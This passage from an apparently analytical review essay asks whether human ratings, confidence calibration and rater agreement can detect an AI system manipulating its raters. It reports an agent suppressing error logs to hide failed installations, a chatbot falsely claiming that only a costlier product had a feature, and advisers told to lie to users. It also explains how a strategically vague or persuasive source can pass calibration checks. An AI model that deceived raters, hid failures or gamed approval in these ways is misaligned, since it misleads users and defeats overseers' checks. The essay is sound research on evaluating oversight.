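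The statistical tests are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Liang and colleagues report a probability of about 4 in 100 million that chance alone would produce such a difference in hindsight ratings, but their calculation treats all 100 people per chatbot as independent. People in the same scenario read the same prepared answers, so the effective sample for comparing the chatbots is closer to ten scenarios than to 200 people. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, which gives the result some support.

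### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already worked out the mathematics of a related problem, in which raters can't see everything the AI has done. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

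The rater has to average over the possibilities:

apparent value = Σ (rater's probability of what happened, given the log) × (its true value)

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, a skipped one is worth 0, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure. The rater then values the silent log at −0.5, so the agent gains 4.5 points by hiding the error, while the computer is just as broken. The agent gains even though the rater knows about the trick and partly allows for it.

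Lang and colleagues call the 4.5 points an overestimation error. An underestimation error is the reverse, where the work is better than it looks. Averaged over everything an AI does:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

Their main theorem follows from this equation. If no behaviour is both truly best and the one that looks best to the rater, then moving from the truly best behaviour to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left-hand side grows. The right-hand side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the fall in underestimation "overjustification", where the AI does worse work to make a good impression. For example, an agent overjustifies when it tries to prove that it did the job by filling the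 log with details nobody wants. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training finds the behaviour that looks best.

None of this requires intent, so it fits the broad definition of manipulation. It also fits the earlier experiments. If outputs are either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject them, the average overestimation error is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved. That share rose in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

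A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues did so in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the correction led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same in the log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the developer could not tell from the ratings which the rater would prefer.

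Liang and colleagues treat the problem Lang and colleagues study as separate from their own, because its raters misjudge what has already happened, while a shopper mispredicts what will happen. But in both cases, waiting for the outcome helps only if the outcome reveals what the rater was missing. A user discovers a failed installation when they try to run the program, but some other failures never come to light.

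Liang and colleagues give an example from their own hindsight-trained chatbot, in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only option A, at $950, had adjustable racks, although option B had them too and cost $770. The customer bought A, and the racks were adjustable. Nothing about owning that dishwasher would expose the false claim, so the customer would have little reason to lower the rating. True utility, which takes the other products into account, is 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81 rather than 1. Showing raters the features of every product, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle hindsight", would solve this in a simulated shop, but nobody gets that information in real life.

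The rater must also learn the outcome from a source that the AI doesn't control. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's investments and falsely reports that they are growing. A hindsight rating based on those reports would be no better than an immediate one.

### Judging decisions by their luck

People who know the outcome of a decision may give it too much weight when they judge the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds. In one, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the decision from −3 to 3, averaging 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success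 raised the rating by 0.70 points.

The students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. Letting it change their ratings anyway is called outcome bias. People told Baron and Hershey that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but they counted them anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and a preregistered plan, and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

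Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was. Baron and Hershey describe Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which people read about an event, learned how it ended and estimated how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told the ending. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this experiment, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failed ones.

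Both biases could make hindsight ratings of good advice too low. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient that an operation has a 92% survival rate, and the patient dies. The family might rate the advice as terrible and feel that the danger had been obvious. Training on such ratings could teach the chatbot to be too cautious.

However, Baron and Hershey explain when outcomes are fair evidence. If the decision maker knows things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision, especially, they add, when decision makers have a motive to deceive whoever evaluates them. A chatbot trained for approval is in much the same position. It has information about the product's features that the customer lacks, and it receives more reward if the customer is impressed.

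Luck also played little part in the shopping experiment. A television either had an 8K screen or it didn't, and the chatbot could usually look this up, so a customer who felt misled after buying one without an 8K screen was usually right. The exceptions were products whose list entry didn't specify the feature. An honest chatbot would say so, but a customer who bought the product anyway and found that it lacked the feature might still blame the chatbot.

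In areas where luck matters more, such as medicine or investment, a single hindsight rating is a poor measure of the advice. An average over many users is better, because better advice leads to good outcomes more often. But if raters mark down visible failures much more than missed opportunities, the average will still favour advice that is too cautious.

### Non-buyers and simulated raters

People who bought nothing in the shopping experiment learned nothing before their second rating, so most of them probably repeated their first. The more customers leave without buying, the steadier a chatbot's ratings therefore look. Based on the utility scores, at most about 23% of the people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings could have left without buying, compared with up to 46% for the other chatbot. Some of the 1.11-point difference may therefore come from differences in who learned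 something before rating again. The gap in true utility doesn't have this problem, because it includes non-buyers and doesn't depend on ratings.

Another objection is that the training used no human ratings. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its decisions to buy or leave matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only 75% or so. A majority vote also hides how much individuals disagree. People chose between the shops based on the conversations, so the check covers immediate preferences, not hindsight ones.

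This matters less for the finished chatbots, since real people tested them. But it leaves open whether training on real people's hindsight ratings would work as well, because a simulated customer with a clear requirement may be much less prone to outcome bias than a person who has just wasted $1,000.

### Ratings from real use

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, and they explained that they had checked other sources or reviewed their options.

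The p-value for the change in trust was 0.045. The extension collected ratings of six qualities, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. The 71 ratings also came from only eight people, so they are not all independent. The study shows that hindsight ratings can be collected in daily life, but it doesn't establish how much they usually differ from immediate ones.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". They found each severe form in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025.

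In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. Those signs often included regret, as when users sent a message that Claude had written and then complained that "it wasn't me".

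Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, each with a single rating of the whole, and did not follow the same users over time. Their comparison therefore can't show that users' approval fell once they saw the consequences, although it looks that way. The method also partly explains the low approval. The study put conversations in this category because the user expressed regret, and someone who has just told the chatbot that they regret its advice is unlikely to click thumbs up.

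A different result is more troubling for hindsight ratings. Users who had adopted a false belief, some of whom had ended relationships or confronted people because of it, rated their conversations more favourably than average. Most of them still held the belief and didn't recognise the harm it had already done, so they would probably have given another thumbs up if asked to rate the conversation again. Only someone with independent knowledge of the facts could have corrected the rating.

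Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favors the same answers as users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not lower the rate of disempowering answers much, but it did not raise it much either, so users' clicks may be a worse guide than the reward models that developers train on.

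People's moods during a conversation can similarly mislead about its long-term effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel slightly better during conversations, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions and did not carry over into long-term wellbeing.

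### An experiment with four groups

A better test would randomise both the quality of the AI's advice and whether people learn the outcome. The shopping experiment randomised only the chatbot, and every buyer learned the outcome. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, by Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, offers a precedent for varying whether people learn the outcome. In that study, people evaluated a decision with no outcome given, as a baseline for measuring how far good and bad outcomes shift the rating.

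Suppose that people are choosing a refurbished laptop and earn a bonus if it lasts a year, which a computer decides at random using known odds. Sound advice recommends a laptop with a 90% chance and gives the figure honestly. Misleading advice recommends one with a 60% chance and claims that it is 90%. Everyone rates the advice at once. Later, half of each group learn what happened to the laptop, the other half get a message with no information in it, and everyone rates again. The second ratings might look like this:

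| | Outcome withheld | Outcome revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Misleading advice | 3.8 | 2.8 |

In this invented example, you can't tell the two kinds of advice apart from their ratings until the raters know the outcome. Learning the outcome lowers the rating by 0.1 points for sound advice and by 1.0 points for misleading advice. The difference, 0.9 points, is the effect of manipulation that raters can detect only in hindsight.

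These averages would arise if everyone whose laptop lasted gave a 4 and everyone whose laptop failed gave a 1. Then 60% of the people who were misled would still rate the advice highly, and 10% of those who got sound advice would give it a low rating. The experiment therefore has to score the advice by its expected result, 0.9 or 0.6, because scoring it by what happened to each laptop would count a misled customer whose laptop lasted as well advised.

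Researchers could also measure outcome bias by showing everyone the true odds after the second rating and asking for a third. Once customers know the odds, the outcome adds nothing to what they know about the advice, so any remaining gap between the ratings of lucky and unlucky customers who got the same advice is bias. Some of the gap in the second ratings is reasonable, because customers who don't yet know the odds have grounds to suspect the advice when the outcome is bad.

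People who decide not to buy should stay in the analysis, and those in the revealed groups should learn how the recommended laptop would have performed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that feedback on whether an assistant was right also teaches people how much to trust it, so each person should make only one purchase.

If the groups that never learn the outcome rated misleading advice lower the second time, some of its appeal would have worn off without any new facts. Developers could then get part of the benefit of hindsight just by asking people a day later, which is much cheaper than tracking what happened to them.

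## Whether raters' confidence reveals manipulation

People who never learn that an AI misled them will probably rate it as highly later as they did at first, but researchers can still ask how confident they are in their answers. If an AI has talked raters into wrong answers, the raters should be more confident than their accuracy justifies. Anyone with ground truth can check this without waiting for consequences. Several experiments have found this overconfidence in people who took advice from an AI. But an honest AI can also cause overconfidence, and an adviser who controls what evidence people see can change their decisions while their confidence still matches their accuracy exactly.

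### Measuring calibration

Raters are calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

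The vertical bars mean that the measure ignores the direction of the error. To see whether raters are overconfident or underconfident, researchers subtract overall accuracy from average confidence. Both measures need a lot of data. With only ten verdicts in each bin, chance alone would make a perfectly calibrated rater look miscalibrated by roughly 10 percentage points.

The Brier score takes the difference between a rater's confidence and the result (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it and averages over all verdicts. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If all the verdicts in a bin have the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

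Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, so it is high when a rater's confidence separates verdicts that are likely to be correct from those that are less likely to be. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy).

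Suppose a rater gives 100 verdicts before using an AI and 100 afterwards. The table shows the "before" results and two ways the rater might have changed.

| | Before | After: overconfident | After: vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 verdicts: confidence, accuracy | 60%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 70%, 70% |
| Other 50 verdicts: confidence, accuracy | 80%, 80% | 100%, 80% | 70%, 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90% | 70% |
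| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The overconfident rater has added 20 points to their confidence in every verdict but can still tell which verdicts are more likely to be right. The vague rater can no longer tell and reports 70% confidence every time. If 70% of the vague rater's verdicts are right, a researcher who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong with them.

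### Paying raters for honest confidence

These measures assume that raters report their true confidence. Whether they do depends partly on how researchers pay them. Under a proper scoring rule, raters maximize their expected pay by reporting honestly. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of a verdict. If the pay is $1 minus the squared error, the rater can expect $0.79 for saying 70% and $0.70 for saying 100%. If the pay is instead one cent for each percentage point assigned to the correct verdict, the rater can expect to earn more by exaggerating, with $0.58 for saying 70% and $0.70 for saying 100%.

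In their experiment on approval training, Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that each output was correct, in steps of 25 points, and counted anything above 50% as approval. At full confidence, raters of programs earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At the 75% level, they earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. Even a rater who was guessing could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, compared with $3 for the 75% level and $2 for "unsure".

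Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%. They warn that the method they used was not a proper scoring rule and that nobody should treat the answers as true probabilities.

Raters were more often fully confident that a wrong reading answer was right after the model's approval training. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers rating them knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The programmers evidently weren't just trying to maximise their pay, since full confidence would have earned more. The payment scheme was the same for both models, so it can't easily explain why confidence changed between them.

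However, the confidence figures cover only wrong outputs. If raters also became more confident in correct outputs, their calibration could have changed much less than these figures suggest. The result adds to the evidence that wrong outputs became more convincing, but it does not measure calibration drift.

### Drift from an honest AI

Calibration drift is a change in the gap between confidence and accuracy. To test for it, researchers have the same people judge comparable items before and after they use an AI:

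drift = (confidence − accuracy) after − (confidence − accuracy) before

In the invented example, the drift is 20 points for the overconfident rater and zero for the vague one. The questions in both rounds must be equally difficult, because harder ones in the second round would lower accuracy and look like drift. Researchers also need a comparison group that answers both rounds without the AI, since practice alone can make people more confident.

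*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 270 people. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated.

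Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's in the middle round, and part of the change remained after the AI was gone. Their accuracy, about 64% on average, did not change significantly. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. For the 25 who were more confident than the AI, moving towards it improved their calibration. In the first round, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17, but this correlation nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

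Some participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less toward the AI's, and by the last round it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Others only watched the AI decide and did not need its advice, but the effect on them was not detectably different. Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence as they imitate other people's.

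Li and colleagues had no control group without an AI and did not match the three rounds for difficulty, so practice or easier questions may have contributed to the drift. But if the AI did cause it, then drift is not proof of manipulation, because the AI's stated confidence was accurate and it had no incentive to mislead anyone.

### An adviser that was always, sometimes or never right

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used an adviser that tried to mislead people. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for and allowed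 it to lie. Participants were told only that their adviser might not always be correct.

On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. Each adviser agreed with the participant's answer on two of the four questions. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

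The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, unlike the 128 in the second. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. The fifth question was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on it. About half the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

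In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online all received feedback, and their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People felt confident about the fifth question, whether or not they were right. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on that question after a conversation.

| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
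| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, confident, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: feedback, confident, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The unhelpful adviser's lead in the third experiment, 48% against 38%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

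Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, when people had little idea of the answer themselves, 61% still followed an adviser they had seen get every question wrong. Trust in the AI also started high. On the first question of the fourth experiment, before the AI had any track record, 83% of the people who disagreed with it switched to its answer.

The one-line hints help explain what people learned from feedback. With feedback, 25% of people followed a helpful hint and 6% followed an unhelpful one. Without feedback, 19% followed a helpful hint and 16% an unhelpful one. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but both were more persuasive when the adviser had a good record. People may simply have learned whether the adviser's answer was a reliable clue, without forming a bond with the adviser.

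Participants noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they said afterwards that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, although they had not relied on it more. They were worse at recognising deception. In the first experiment, people with the unhelpful adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at an average of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

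### How much of the rise in confidence was real

On the fifth question of the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Some of this apparent drift in confidence would be regression to the mean, because the researchers deliberately picked a question with a low confidence rating. Some of those ratings would have been low partly by chance, and would have gone up if people had answered again.

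Regression to the mean can't explain all of the 55-point rise in confidence. Average confidence across all 30 questions was about 65%, so regression could have raised the low ratings to about 65% at most, and only if they had been low entirely by chance. At least 11 of the 55 points must have come from something else, most likely the conversation. We don't know how many of the other 44 also did, because nobody answered the same questions twice without an adviser.

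Accuracy stayed flat partly because of the study's design. The adviser always disagreed with the students, so it argued for the truth when they had been wrong and for a falsehood when they had been right. If it was equally persuasive in both cases, its successes would cancel out and accuracy would stay near 50%. An adviser that was just as persuasive but usually right would have raised accuracy along with confidence.

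The confidence ratings are also hard to compare with accuracy, because the researchers treated 0% as "entirely unsure", but someone who is entirely unsure between two answers still has a 50% chance of being right. On that reading, a rating of 21% means a 60.5% chance of being right, and 76% means 88%. The gap between confidence and accuracy then grows from about 10 points to 41, an increase of roughly 31 points. Subtracting accuracy from the raw ratings would instead give an increase of 59 points.

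Results from other questions also show how much the choice of question matters:

| | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first four questions (confident, half right) | 91% → 86% | 50% → 58% |
| Experiment 1, fifth question (unsure, about half right) | 21% → 76% | 51% → 47% |
| Experiment 3, fifth question (confident, all right) | 95% → 81% | 100% → 71% |
| Experiment 4, fifth question (confident, half right) | 90% → 78% | 50% → 61% |

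Confidence rose where it had been low and fell where it had been high, as regression to the mean would predict. In the third experiment, confidence fell, but accuracy fell much further, so people were still overconfident. In the fourth, people became less overconfident, even though half of the advice on that question was wrong. Researchers could find drift in either direction by choosing different questions, so they should pick the questions for a drift test at random.

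Across all four experiments, AI advisers made false statements in 94% of conversations where they argued for a wrong answer and in 7% of those where they argued for the right one. Yet on the fifth question of the first two experiments, participants' confidence moved about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones. A researcher therefore could not have told from the size of the change in confidence which participants the adviser had lied to.

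The researchers paid nothing for correct answers, and people may be more careful when more is at stake. The researchers also measured confidence straight after the conversation, and the effect may fade with time. The adviser misled people because it was told to, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice but not whether training on ratings makes an AI give it.

### Longer explanations

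Confidence can also rise because of features of an answer that are unrelated to whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, based on the model's explanation. The questions came from academic subjects and trivia, and few participants had the knowledge to check the answers themselves.

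Steyvers and colleagues showed some participants explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probability was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the shortest, compared with 50% for guessing.

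The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and newer models may write explanations that are easier to check. Steyvers and colleagues set no limit on the explanations' length, so the extra length wasn't an attempt to fool anyone. But if training for approval favoured long explanations, raters' confidence would rise even if every sentence was true.

The models' explanations often left out useful information the models had about their own reliability. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 75 to 78% on the same measure, while people who read the standard explanations scored about 59 to 60%. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where an explanation's wording matched the model's own confidence, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers.

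### True examples that support a wrong guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how true information can make people overconfident. They gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule (all three must be even). Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and got another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

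In this kind of task, many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The example 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it is true but doesn't help. The example 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chatbot's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
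| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

With default behaviour, participants became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. With random examples, confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of those people were wrong too. In the random group, 16% dropped out before their last confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group with confirming examples, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in confidence.

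Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would make this mistake if they didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. Suppose someone thinks the two rules are equally likely, and that only one in 20 random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If they believe that 8, 10, 12 came up at random, they should consider it 20 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the other, and their confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 95%. If they know that the chatbot picks examples to match their guess, they would expect to see 8, 10, 12 under either rule, and their confidence should stay at 50%.

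Each person therefore becomes surer of their own first guess, while the group gets no closer to the truth. This rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy shows that something is wrong with how people interpret the evidence, but not whether the chatbot was flattering them, following what it took to be their instructions or trying to mislead them.

### A calibrated judge who convicts too many people

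The strongest argument against using confidence to detect manipulation comes from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

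The prosecutor can choose what to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. The best investigation for him always incriminates the guilty, and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of all defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. A more thorough investigation would have cleared all the innocent defendants, and she would have convicted only 30%. A less thorough one would have incriminated more innocent defendants, so the probability that an incriminated defendant was guilty would have fallen below 50% and she would have convicted no one.

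The judge is perfectly calibrated throughout. Of the 60 people she thinks are 50% likely to be guilty, 30 are, and she is right about all 40 people she is sure are innocent. Her accuracy also stays the same. If she acquits everyone, she is right 70 times, and with the investigation she is right about 30 convictions and 40 acquittals. Her average confidence in her verdicts stays at 70% too, because she is certain of the 40 acquittals and 50% sure of the 60 convictions, so a drift test would find no change.

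If conviction stands for a rater's approval and innocence for a wrong output, approval has risen from 0 to 60% and the false positive rate from 0 to 43%. A researcher could tell from ground truth, but not from the judge's confidence, that the judge was convicting many innocent people.

It is debatable whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. She knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation as he did, and she weighs the result correctly. This looks more like rational persuasion under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but it counts as manipulation under the broad definition because his wish for convictions shaped what she saw. Most raters know much less about how an AI chose its evidence than the judge knows about the prosecutor's investigation, so they may become overconfident, like Batista and Griffiths' participants.

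Manipulation in the stricter sense can leave calibration intact too. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and backs every answer, right or wrong, with an invented quotation. If the quotations make raters 80% confident in every answer, the raters are perfectly calibrated, even though the model has misrepresented the evidence each time. Li and colleagues' results with an honest AI suggest that drift in calibration, when it does occur, is not proof of manipulation.

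### Passing a calibration test while holding back information

A judge who didn't know the prosecutor's strategy could instead check his record over many cases. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) analyse what happens when people trust an expert as long as the expert's forecasts are calibrated. Their example is a weather forecaster in a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster would give an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one.

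In their ten-day example, a second forecaster says only 60% or 40%. It rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and on two of the five with a 40% forecast, so this forecaster passes the test as well as the honest one does, despite being vague. A third, who exaggerates by always saying 100% or 0%, fails.

Jain and Perchet prove that an expert can use this freedom strategically. In the long run, a calibrated expert can blend forecasts, for instance by giving some likely and some unlikely cases the same middling probability, as long as the blended figure is right on average. With the right blend, the expert can do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, even though the decision-maker knows nothing about the strategy. The proof assumes that the outcome becomes known every time and that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to make the expert avoid failing. Jain and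 Perchet also cite an earlier result that a forecaster can pass such tests without knowing anything about how the weather works.

The Brier score does distinguish the two calibrated forecasters. Over the ten days, the honest one scores 0.16 and the vague one 0.24, because their resolutions are 0.09 and 0.01. But a forecaster could also have low resolution because they lacked information, not because they were being strategic. A researcher would have to find out what the forecaster knew, or compare the forecasts with those of someone who had the same information and no stake in the decision, to tell which was true.

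## Whether agreement among raters is a sign of truth

A misled rater can still be perfectly calibrated, so one person's confidence may not reveal the mistake. Researchers often ask several people to judge the same answer instead, and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is reliable. For example, *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, concluded from the strong agreement among three raters that their consensus was a stable reference for testing an AI judge. But if an AI's argument misleads every rater in the same way, they will agree on a wrong verdict.

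### Eleven raters who are right 60% of the time

The mathematical case for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose that voters choose between two options, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that one voter being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n:

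chance of a correct majority = Σ (ways to choose k voters from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every k greater than n ÷ 2. The results for two values of p are:

| Number of raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If right and wrong answers are equally common and raters judge each kind correctly 60% of the time, the odds that a unanimous verdict from eleven raters is correct are 1.5^11 to 1, or about 86 to 1.

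Agreement is the most convincing evidence of truth when raters have different beliefs and methods. Such raters usually make different mistakes, so if they all reach the same verdict, the most likely explanation is that it's true. Researchers rely on this too. The ground truth in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of readers whose approval no AI was trying to win.

### One argument for every rater

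The last column of the table shows the effect of a persuasive argument that lowers each rater's accuracy from 60% to 40%. A majority of eleven raters is then right only 25% of the time, and hiring more raters lowers that percentage further.

Something similar could have happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the false positive rate rose from 41% to 65% after training with the task-specific reward. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing and the raters had judged independently, a majority of eleven raters would have approved 27% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after it. The panel would have approved fewer wrong answers than a single rater before training, but far more afterwards.

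Raters are also not independent when they all read the same argument, because it can lead them to the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the shared evidence, and for people who rate an AI, it is often the AI's answer.

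Suppose that three quarters of a model's answers come with sound arguments, and raters are right about 70% of the time on these. The other quarter come with misleading arguments, and raters are right only 30% of the time. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of eleven is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if their errors were independent. Adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 75% either, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong about the misleading quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general result that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half of those in which they favour neither side. Training that makes misleading arguments more common lowers this maximum.

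### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who each approve 90% of answers will agree most of the time even if neither reads anything. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each approved answers at their usual rate but independently of the other. In this example it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The guide says researchers generally accept values above 0.6.

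Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each judges only some of the items, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, three raters scored correctness from 0 to 2 and often split between 1 and 2. Alpha was 0.69, while Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that gives no credit for near misses, was 0.52 for the same scores.

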